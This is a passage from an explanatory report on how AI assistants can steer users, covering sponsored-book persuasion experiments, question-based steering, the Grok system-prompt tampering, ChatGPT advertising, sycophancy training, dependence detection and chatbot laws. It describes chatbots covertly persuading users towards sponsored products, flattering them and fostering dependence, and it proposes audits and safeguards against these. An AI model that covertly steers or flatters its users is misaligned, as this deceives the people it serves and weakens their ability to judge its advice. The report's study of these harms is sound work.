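The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

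| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Order alone had little effect compared with random choice, which would have led people to pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Telling the model to persuade had a large effect with all five models. People chose sponsored books more often when the model added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. The models praised nearly all the sponsored books, so the effect of praise is hard to estimate. They rarely made outright false claims.

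The rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one, so labels may help somewhat.

The participants expected a free book, and the sponsored books were no worse on average because the researchers had picked them at random. People in every condition were about equally willing to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. The experiment shows that the chatbot changed people's choices, but not that it left them worse off. After the researchers explained what the chatbot had done, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and by 1 point among those who had used search. Some people evidently objected to the influence once they knew about it.

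Users are unlikely to detect a sponsor's influence from a drop in answer quality. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), prompting models to work adverts into their replies lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

### Steering by asking

An assistant can also steer users through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulated shoppers who answered one question before a separate program, which had no information about the sponsor, recommended a product. In one case, the question was whether comfort or battery life mattered more in headphones. The shopper truthfully chose comfort, and the program recommended the more comfortable pair. But the question left out a feature that the shopper cared about three times as much, and the rival pair was better on that feature.

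A shopper who cared most about comfort would have given the same answer and received the same advice, which would have been right for them. The two transcripts would be identical, so nobody could tell from reading one whether the assistant had served the user.

Across 40 simulated cases, questions designed to favour the sponsor raised the sponsor's share of choices from 40% to 70%. Telling the model that the platform benefited from one product, while asking it to stay helpful, had no effect. The simulation was small and involved no people, but it is a reason not to assume that every commercial interest distorts an assistant's advice.

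### The change to Grok's instructions

Anyone who can edit a widely used assistant's system prompt can change what millions of people read. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation so that it directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised stricter reviews of such changes and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

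People noticed the instruction because it affected answers that had nothing to do with South Africa. Otherwise, few readers would have had reason to suspect anything. That February, users had found a subtler instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval. Publishing prompts would expose an instruction like that one, provided the company publishes the prompt it actually uses, but would not expose a slant that came from post-training.

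### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives a company a lasting financial reason to steer its users. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the Free and Go plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Adverts carry a "sponsored" label and appear separately from the answer. OpenAI matches them to the conversation and to the user's past chats and earlier responses to adverts, though users can switch personalisation off. It says it will not show them near topics such as health or politics, or to users it believes are under 18.

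OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. By the end of August, adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October that the service covered 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a newer format that shows visual adverts while ChatGPT generates an image.

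ChatGPT's adverts are selected by a separate system from the one that writes its replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the advert system uses a language model to interpret the user's intent over several messages, and holds auctions among advertisers. By OpenAI's account, adverts chosen using the conversation do not influence ChatGPT's replies.

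Separate systems for adverts and answers remove the most direct way for an advertiser to change an answer. OpenAI could still consider advertising revenue when it trains or chooses the model that writes the answers, though it says it optimises answers for what is most helpful. OpenAI reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence against steering, because people who do not notice steering have no reason to lose trust.

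OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in September of "Sponsored Agents", in which clicking an advert opens a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The user can know who is paying, so the persuasion is open. This resembles the labelled condition in the book experiment, where more than half of participants still chose a sponsored book.

### Orders, data and incentives

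In the Grok case, someone deliberately gave the model an order. People who do this have a reason to hide it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain descriptions of campaign contacts. Respondents judged openly persuasive contacts less acceptable than informative ones, and contacts by AI less acceptable than those by humans.

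A model can also learn a bias from its data that nobody intended, and people who use the model can then pick it up. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI that had learned a bias. They changed their minds in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and almost never where it agreed.

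A commercial objective can produce steering that nobody ordered and that was not in the training data. Suppose a developer adds a small reward in post-training for replies that lead to a sale, and recommendations of headphones B therefore score 0.05 higher than recommendations of headphones A. If the assistant recommended A and B equally often before, training with a β of 0.25 raises the odds of B to exp(0.05 / 0.25), or about 1.22 to 1, so it then recommends B 55% of the time. An investigator would find a harmless-looking reward for sales but no instruction to favour B. Choosing between finished versions of the assistant by their sales could have a similar effect.

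### A million changed choices

Suppose 100 million people ask their assistants whether to buy A or B. One in five follows the recommendation, and the others divide evenly. If assistants recommend B 55% of the time instead of 50%, B gains 5% of the 20 million people who follow the recommendation, or one million buyers. Its share of sales rises from 50% to 51%.

None of those buyers could detect this, because each saw a single answer, which an unbiased assistant would have given half the time. If the woman on the train thought there was a 10% chance that her assistant leaned towards B in this way, a recommendation of B should raise her estimate only to about 11%.

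The calculation assumes all the assistants favour the same brands. If rival companies' assistants favoured different brands, much of the effect would cancel out. Even a million changed purchases might cost each buyer very little.

Elections are a more serious case. Mor Naaman, a researcher on both writing studies, told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election. If the slanted assistant changed one vote for every hundred people who consulted it about their vote, two million of the state's roughly seven million voters would have to consult it to change that many votes. The race would also have to be very close.

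### How an auditor could find it

An outside auditor can cheaply use a program to ask an assistant the same question thousands of times, enough to distinguish a 55% recommendation rate from 50%. Detecting the resulting one-point change in what people buy would be much harder.

The auditor's main difficulty is finding a fair comparison. Li ran each simulated case twice, swapping the sponsorship between products. An outside auditor cannot swap real sponsors, but could buy adverts for randomly chosen products and check whether the assistant's answers began to favour them. An auditor could also compare answers before and after adverts reached a country, using countries without adverts as a control. Comparing free users with paying subscribers would be less reliable, because the free and paid plans may use different models.

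The audit should cover the whole conversation as well as the final recommendation. When Salvi and colleagues told models to hide their intent, the models still wrote 29 more words about each sponsored book than about the others. In Li's simulation, an AI judge found all 20 of the steered recommendations it checked consistent with the conversation. The judge detected the steering only on a separate measure of whether the questions had covered both products' strengths.

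Auditors would also need to test the consumer app, since assistants can behave differently through an API. Fresh test accounts could miss a slant that applies only to users with a certain history. An audit can show that answers favour whoever pays, but auditors would need the company's records to find out whether an order or an incentive caused this.

### Is any answer neutral?

An assistant answering the headphone question has to mention something first and leave something out. A critic could therefore say that "steering" is only a name for influence one dislikes. Some evidence suggests that even an assistant meant to be neutral influences people. The neutral assistant in Fisher and colleagues' study declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a political test. Yet both Democrats and Republicans moved in a liberal direction when they asked it about multifamily housing or a law on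 the wildlife trade. The facts it gave may have justified the change, but it still had to choose which facts to give.

The objection is a good reason not to demand perfect neutrality, but it does not excuse covert steering, because an auditor can detect a hidden interest without knowing what the neutral answer would be. If the assistant says it recommends B because B is comfortable, but recommends B less often when A's maker pays the commission instead, comfort was not the real reason.

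A political slant learned from data is harder to judge than a paid one, because there is no payment to swap. An auditor can swap the parties' names in a question, but the parties' records may differ, so a different answer isn't necessarily biased. Reasonable people will also disagree about what belongs in a fair summary of the death penalty debate. A developer can still tell users what instructions it has given the model on such subjects. Many users would accept an instruction to give the best case for each side, but few would accept one to ignore sources critical of the company's owner.

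## What reduces these harms, and at what cost?

When an audit exposes a biased assistant, developers can retrain the model, test it before release, monitor its conversations or redesign the app around it, and lawmakers can require some of these changes. Most of these remedies have drawbacks. Training an assistant to flatter less can make it stubborn, and finding users who have become dependent requires analysing their most private messages.

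### Rating advice after the outcome

People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, which is partly why training on ratings rewards flattery. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters the outcome first. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and would let bad advice harm people, so a language model simulates the outcome. If a shopper buys a television because the assistant falsely promised 8K resolution, the rater finds out before scoring the conversation.

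The simulated outcome must not depend on what the assistant claimed. A rater who has to guess the outcome will rely on the assistant's description, so the assistant can get a better score by raising expectations. If the outcome is based on the television's real specifications, the assistant can't improve its score by making false promises.

When raters scored praise for the novelist's flat chapter 0.5 higher than frank criticism, the trained assistant praised it 88% of the time. Suppose the raters first see a simulated year in which every literary agent declines the book, and then score praise 0.5 lower than criticism. With the same β, the trained assistant would praise the chapter only 12% of the time.

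Liang and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, using a larger model as the rater. They then had 200 people each use one of the two versions to shop for products whose features only the assistant could see.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
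| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The hindsight version scored almost as high on immediate satisfaction, but a company that compared the two versions only by users' chat ratings would have had no reason to choose it.

Shopping is an easy case because facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution are clear-cut. Simulating how a marriage would go after frank advice involves far more guesswork. Hindsight training also improved scores only slightly on a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.685, compared with 0.667 after hindsight training and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings. If an assistant has changed what its user wants, the user's later ratings will reflect those changed wants.

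### Teaching a model to hold its ground

Developers can also train a model not to give in to unsupported objections. They collect cases where a user objects to a correct answer without offering a reason, and reward the model for keeping the answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested what else this training changes. They gave four small open models either a wrong suggestion, worded as "I think the answer is", or a reference note with real evidence. A good assistant should ignore the wrong suggestion and accept the evidence.

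Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure, averaged over four sets of questions. Training it to resist reduced how often it gave in on fact-checking questions by 33 percentage points, but also made it 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given the evidence. On questions about obscure people and works, the same training improved both resistance and correction, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Teaching the two skills together helped, but every model still had at least one set of questions on which the skills did not both improve. Qwen3-8B rarely gave in before the training and did so more often afterwards.

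Training an assistant to resist pushback can help or hurt, depending on how often its first answers are right. Suppose users challenge 100 answers, and the users who are right supply evidence. Suppose also that after training, the assistant abandons 40% of its correct answers instead of 70%, but corrects only 30% of its wrong ones instead of 60%. If 80 of its first answers were correct, it ends with 54 correct answers instead of 36. If only 30 were correct, it ends with 39 instead of 51. On general knowledge, the assistant is more likely to start with mostly correct answers. But users know far more than the assistant about personal matters such as their own marriage, so the training could do harm in these conversations, where flattery is also most common.

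Making models more confident in their facts would probably not be enough to stop them from giving in to users' objections. Yao and colleagues found that when a user's objection names an alternative answer, most post-trained models abandon high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

Fixing the ratings may not be enough either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports tests of SmolLM3, a small open model, at successive stages of training. After learning from example answers, the model validated the user in 81% of replies to open-ended requests for advice. After also training on preferences, the finished model did so in 74%. For that model, developers would need to fix the example answers as well as the ratings.

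Anthropic halved sycophancy in relationship advice, which suggests that targeted training can work on large models. A fuller test would also count how often the newer model disagreed without good reason. Users may dislike the change of tone, as Naveed and Fain's participants did.

### Written rules of behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and use them in training and testing. OpenAI's, the Model Spec, contains hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes avoiding sycophancy as a default. It also states that OpenAI intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

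*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short test conversations, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of tests and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. We should expect some improvement, because OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since it trained the older models. The tests use simple everyday situations, and the paper gives no separate figure for sycophancy. The conversations are also too short to show whether someone comes to rely on an assistant over months.

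A rule does little if nobody checks before release whether the model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update, and *SpecEval* (2025) cites this as an example of the gap between promise and behaviour. The commitment about revenue and time on site is harder to check because it concerns what the company aims for in training, which outsiders can't see from the model's replies.

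Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) says Claude should avoid flattering people or encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

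Askell and colleagues argue that training a model to follow a narrow rule can affect its behavior more broadly. If a developer trained a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help the person, the model might learn to put protecting itself above the user's needs. This is plausible, but they present it as their current understanding and give no experimental evidence. They also accept that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. For example, it is easier for an auditor to count how often an assistant mentions a therapist than to score whether it showed the right amount of concern.

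### Tests that can stop a release

Ma and colleagues' results show a flaw in simple sycophancy benchmarks, which would give a model that never changed its answer a perfect score for resisting pressure. Benchmarks should also reward accepting good evidence. In companionship benchmarks, AI judges agree more on which models encourage attachment most than on whether a given model encourages it at all. Both kinds of benchmark are more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant than for declaring one safe. Developers should also run them on the finished app, which can flatter users more than the model alone does.

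A test protects users only if a bad result can delay a launch. Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used its safety tests to block releases mainly over direct harms, such as helping a malicious user. In May 2025 it promised to also treat problems with personality, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early.

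That promise addresses the actual mistake, which was that OpenAI overruled testers who had sensed a problem. It would be easier to trust if the company published a threshold before each test, since otherwise it can decide afterwards how much flattery is too much. Keeping the promise means delaying releases, sometimes because of an impression that turns out to be wrong. OpenAI also acknowledges that tests find only the problems somebody has thought to look for.

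### Looking for dependence in chat logs

Emotional dependence develops across many conversations, so a test of single replies will miss it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. The researchers defined 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified, and labelled every message by hand.

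At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the 114 chat histories, but in only about 10% of users' messages. Five histories contained 61% of the labelled messages. The researchers saw signs of harm linked to the AI in 10.5% of histories, but some of the labels are very broad. One user counted as treating the AI as a genuine companion after asking about its "life as a spy". One of the negative emotions the researchers discuss is a woman's regret, after a chat, that she had mocked her boyfriend's interests. That regret may have been a good outcome.

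Nguyen and colleagues then used open language models to look for each behaviour. For 12 of the 14, at least one set-up met their standard. None did for saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people or for returning compulsively. These are among the behaviours a developer would most want to catch, but they were also the rarest, with six examples between them.

The models classified one message at a time, using up to five messages before it and five after as context. A developer would still have to combine these classifications into a judgment about the whole history, and either wait for the later messages or classify each message without them.

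False alarms would also make up a much larger share of flags in practice than in the test, where one message in five showed the behaviour. Suppose a detector catches 80% of messages that show emotional dependence and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In the test, 80% of its flags would be correct. But only 1.4% of the messages in the donated histories showed emotional dependence, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct there. Someone who sent 1,000 ordinary messages would get about 50 flags, so a system that counted flags would mostly identify people who send many messages.

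Monitoring also intrudes on privacy. The conversations cover sex, illness and family quarrels, and they describe relatives who never agreed to take part. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could keep the results as a profile of each user, or reuse them to increase engagement. A company willing to exploit its users could use the results to identify those who are lonely and find it hard to leave.

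The researchers ran their models on their own equipment, so the chats never went to an outside AI company. A developer could protect privacy further by running the detector on the user's device, keeping only a running total and showing it to the user first. More intrusive responses should require better evidence. If the detector flags someone wrongly, being asked "What do you think yourself?" is a small annoyance, but being cut off from a companion they value could do them more harm than dependence would.

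### Changing the product

Some safeguards change the app rather than the model. OpenAI already offers break reminders and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Most trial evidence for such features comes from phones and social media.

| Safeguard | Closest trial evidence | Tested in an assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks and time limits | Limits that people set for themselves cut social media use by 22 minutes a day | Apparently not |
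| Fewer unprompted messages | Three daily batches of phone notifications improved attention and mood | Apparently not |
| Turning memory off | People felt equally close to an AI with and without memory over five days | Only over short periods |
| Referral to other people | Texting another student reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did | Not as a referral |
| Polite farewells | People left sooner than after a manipulative reply | Yes, in a 15-minute chat |

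Having the assistant say a polite goodbye when the user leaves has the most direct evidence of reducing harm, and it has no downside for the user. Time limits are promising because the people who used them had chosen to. A pop-up that a company imposes every few hours is a weaker version of a time limit, and people can dismiss it without reading.

Deleting an assistant's memories seems unlikely to make users much less attached to it, but it would stop the assistant from bringing a delusion into a new chat and would leave less personal data for anyone to exploit. Users would have to explain everything again, and the assistant might lose a useful reminder that they wanted honest criticism.

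Referral can backfire. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a chatbot encouraged a woman struggling with family problems to see a therapist. She replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. A referral to someone she could reach, such as a free service or a particular friend, might have worked better. The student trial gives some reason to expect this, since its participants were paired with a real person who wrote back.

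### What the law requires

Laws on chatbots differ most in whom they protect.

| Law | Who is covered | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Users of companion chatbots, with extra protection for known minors | Disclosure that it is an AI if people might be misled; a protocol for suicidal users; break reminders for minors every three hours | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
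| New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025 | Users of AI companions, of any age | A protocol for suicidal users; regular reminders that the companion isn't human | State attorney general |
| New York's S9051B, from January 2027 | Minors and users of unknown age, on most chatbots | No "unsafe" features, including flattery | State attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025 | People in the EU, for any AI system | No manipulation or exploitation of vulnerability that distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | National authorities, with fines up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

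New York's new law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes furthest in regulating how an assistant talks. It covers AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", not just products sold as companions, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). A customer-service bot is exempt only if it can't discuss anything else. The law bans 12 categories of behavior, including flattery, claiming a relationship with the user and presenting outputs as the AI's own opinions, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. A court could order a company to shut down a chatbot or destroy data, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

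California also added rules in September 2026 that require developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

China's internet regulator published broader draft rules in December 2025. They cover services offered to the public that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, including adults. Providers could not design these services to be addictive or to replace human contact. They would have to assess users' dependence, intervene in serious cases, prompt users to take a break after two hours and let them leave easily. The regulator could order changes or suspend a service. Assessing dependence would require monitoring users in ways that make their privacy hard to protect.

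The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies to explain how they assess their companion chatbots' effects on children. Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI and that President Trump has warned states not to regulate it.

### What the laws miss

A hypothetical fifty-year-old woman talks to a general assistant about her marriage every night. It takes her side slightly too often, though no single reply is shocking, and over a year she stops consulting her sister. If SB 243 covers her assistant at all, she must be told she is talking to an AI, and there must be a protocol in case she becomes suicidal. She already knows she is talking to an AI, and knowing this doesn't reduce the effect of flattery. New York's new law stops protecting her once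 she proves she is an adult.

Article 5 could in principle apply to her, because the AI Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time. But a regulator would have to identify a manipulative technique, which is difficult if the model learned the habit from ratings, and then show that it was likely to cause significant harm. Covert selling may also escape Article 5 because significant harm would be hard to show, since the readers steered towards sponsored e-books were about as willing to keep them.

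Ordinary consumer-protection law covers adult users and general assistants more easily. Eight states have sued OpenAI under it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But if they win mainly on the claim that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, the company could comply by toning down its advertising without changing the assistant.

### Free expression and choice

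A ban on flattery regulates what an assistant expresses, so it raises free-speech problems that a disclosure rule mostly avoids. To enforce it, the state may have to judge whether praise was deserved, for example when an assistant compliments a child's poem. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that New York's law doesn't make clear where encouragement ends and flattery begins. The law's text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate), includes a section on rulemaking, so regulators may be able to clarify this. Until they do, a cautious company could remove ordinary kindness from its assistant along with the flattery.

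American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. Rules about a company's conduct, such as a ban on messages that make users feel guilty for trying to leave, would probably be easier to defend than rules about a chatbot's praise or opinions.

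Protecting children also affects adults. Every user gets the child's version until the company establishes that they are an adult, according to Brinsa (2026) in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, says companies must offer a way to prove age without government ID and delete the data afterwards. That reduces the loss of privacy, but adults must still pass a check before having a private conversation. The Business Council, a business lobby, objected to an earlier draft in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the bill would in effect ban minors from useful general-purpose tools. A company that finds the rules too vague might indeed exclude all minors, and some of them would lose a good tutor.

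For adults, the case against banning warmth is stronger. Some people have few other sources of comfort, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling their attachment "overreliance" assumes a view of how people ought to live. A default that users can change respects their own views better than a ban does. The assistant would be candid unless a user explicitly asked for encouragement, and would then ask every few months whether they still wanted it. A company could abuse this by presenting the flattering setting as the friendly one, so regulators would do better to examine how the company presents the choice than to judge the assistant's compliments.

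## Would a plateau make these harms better or worse?

A plateau would give people more time for trials, release tests and laws. It would also change how companies compete. While models are improving, a company can win users by releasing a smarter one. If every company's model were equally capable, each would need another way to attract and keep users.

### Competing without a better model

Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, studied worldwide app data for seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. In the month after each of 15 major model launches, the assistants' combined daily users rose by about 14% on average. New models also bring press coverage, so the launches may not have caused all of that growth. But if they caused some of it, a plateau would remove one way for companies to gain customers without taking them from rivals. Companies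 would then have to keep the users they have and earn more from each.

OpenAI has plenty of room to earn more from ChatGPT. Cohen and colleagues estimate that over 90% of its users never pay, and that its mobile apps bring in about $9 per user a year. OpenAI reportedly projected a loss of about $14 billion for 2026. Cohen and colleagues expect the pressure to make money to intensify when growth slows or investors lose patience. OpenAI could respond by expanding ChatGPT's existing advertising business.

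*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes the usual pattern, which economists call "invest then harvest". A company first competes hard for customers, then profits from them once they would find it difficult to leave. The maker of an assistant could do this by raising the price, showing more adverts or having the assistant check in more often. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that as models become cheaper to run, profits move to the interface and the stored memory. The investor Tunguz sees this as an opportunity, because an assistant that remembers its user's name and past work can keep that user loyal "even if the model isn't state of the art".

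### What does it cost to leave?

A user has reason to leave an assistant when

monthly loss from staying × months of expected use > cost of moving

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users to choose between hypothetical plans, and estimated that they would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers. Someone who expects to use an assistant for two more years would therefore gain about $155 by moving to an equally good one without sponsored answers. They would stay if moving took $200 worth of time and trouble, but leave if an import tool reduced that to $20. The dollar figures are rough because nobody in the survey spent real money.

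Researchers disagree about how hard it is to switch assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) calls the difficulty negligible, because anyone can open another browser tab. It also found that users of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were almost equally satisfied, at 3.78 to 3.80 out of 5. People do switch. ChatGPT's share of unique users across apps and the web fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense led to a surge in ChatGPT uninstalls. But Zou found that although four in five users had tried a second assistant, only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks.

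Someone who wants a recipe can switch assistants by opening a new tab. The retired novelist would lose much more by switching, because his assistant has a year of notes on his book and his family. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that when the stored material is intimate, leaving is hard psychologically as well as practically. No data support this theory yet, though it fits what users said when companies changed their AI companions.

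Companies have begun to make it easier to switch to their assistants. Google invites people to bring chat histories and summaries from other assistants into Gemini (*ICYMI*, 2026), and Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, describes a similar process for Claude. Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), in *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, distinguishes a user's transcripts from the profile an assistant has built from them. Most major chatbots let people download the transcripts. Google and Meta accept these files from other services, while Claude takes a summary of the other assistant's memory instead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will eventually handle the switch for users, so the only things that will keep customers from leaving in the long run are material they cannot export and other people who refuse to move.

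A company gains when people can join easily and loses when they can leave easily, so it has little reason to let them export everything. ProMarket reported that in 2025 executives at Sirius XM, a satellite radio company, expected to retain more subscribers because a court had suspended a federal rule requiring easy cancellation. Assistant companies would have similar reasons to welcome weak rules on exporting an assistant's memory.

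An export file also can't carry a personality. The people who protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o still had their accounts and old chats.

Easier switching mainly limits harms that users notice and dislike, such as adverts. It would limit flattery less, since participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study tended to prefer the sycophantic assistant. If models were equally capable and users could switch freely, a company that made its assistant more candid might lose users faster.

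### Cheap enough for a toy

Even if the best models stopped improving, adequate ones could keep getting cheaper. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a mid-2025 study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. In that study, open models, which anyone can download, reached about 90% of closed models' performance and cost $0.23 per million tokens (pieces of words), compared with $1.86 for closed models.

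Suppose a talking toy processes 50,000 tokens a day, or about 18 million a year. At those prices, a closed model would cost about $34 a year and an open one about $4, which a manufacturer could include in the price of the toy. Many such manufacturers would have nobody working on sycophancy or emotional dependence. They could also make a small model more persuasive by having a reward model choose its replies.

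Regulators' job is easier now because ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini account for nearly 90% of the time people spend in assistant apps, according to Sensor Tower. A plateau could let many smaller makers catch up, but low prices alone might not bring them many customers. On OpenRouter, where changing models is relatively easy, closed models still processed about 80% of the tokens.

### What would people do with the time?

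A plateau would most directly help researchers. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their trials on GPT-4o in early 2026, and OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT in February. During a plateau, people could still be using a similar assistant when a five-year trial ended. Researchers could then track participants' marriages, friendships and careers instead of asking them how they feel after three weeks.

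This requires both the model's ability and the product to stay the same. Researchers would need companies to keep a version unchanged throughout a trial, and a company might refuse if it found a safety problem halfway through.

Kirk and colleagues' participants grew more attached even as they came to enjoy the warmer models less, so waiting for the novelty to wear off would help less than it seems.

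Users learn quickly from mistakes they can see, such as a recommendation for a closed restaurant. They can also learn to use protective settings. In Zou's survey, more than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant's maker trained on them. Those who knew had adopted 0.34 more protective tools, out of five, than otherwise similar people who did not. That is twice the difference associated with an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Knowledge may not be the cause, since people who like adjusting settings probably also read about them. Knowing about a hidden slant is less useful than knowing about a privacy setting, because there may be nothing to switch off, and warnings did not protect people who wrote with slanted suggestions.

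### The "normal technology" view

The best-known argument that society has time to adapt does not assume a plateau. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a technology, so its effects can spread only as fast as people and organisations change. Electric generators made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Factories gained from them only after owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work.

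In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They also say AI companions and the harms of sycophancy took most observers by surprise, so they recommend resilience, the capacity to respond quickly to harms nobody predicted.

On this view, a plateau would matter less than how companies deploy the models they already have, so legislators have no reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against drastic policies based on fears of superintelligence, but a legal scholar notes in a Jotwell review that their argument does not extend to laws against harms generative AI already causes.

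AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim of slow adoption. The group, which expects very rapid progress, argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and they bypass institutions. A hospital may spend months vetting a tool that predicts sepsis, but the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a technology is different from heavy use, and that surveys of doctors often count mundane tasks such as transcribing notes.

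For personal assistants, the critics seem to be right about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for measures of how long people use AI, not just how many have tried it. In June 2026 Sensor Tower projected that people would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of the year, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. The novelist does not need approval from a medical director or purchasing committee to use his assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this point, noting that people who adopted dial-up internet in the 1990s learned to use it while it was still slow and expensive, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once.

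Their account of institutions holds up better, since a court, a regulator or a launch committee can act without a breakthrough in AI. But institutions have to notice a harm first, and there is no obvious victim when an assistant agrees with its users slightly too much for a year.

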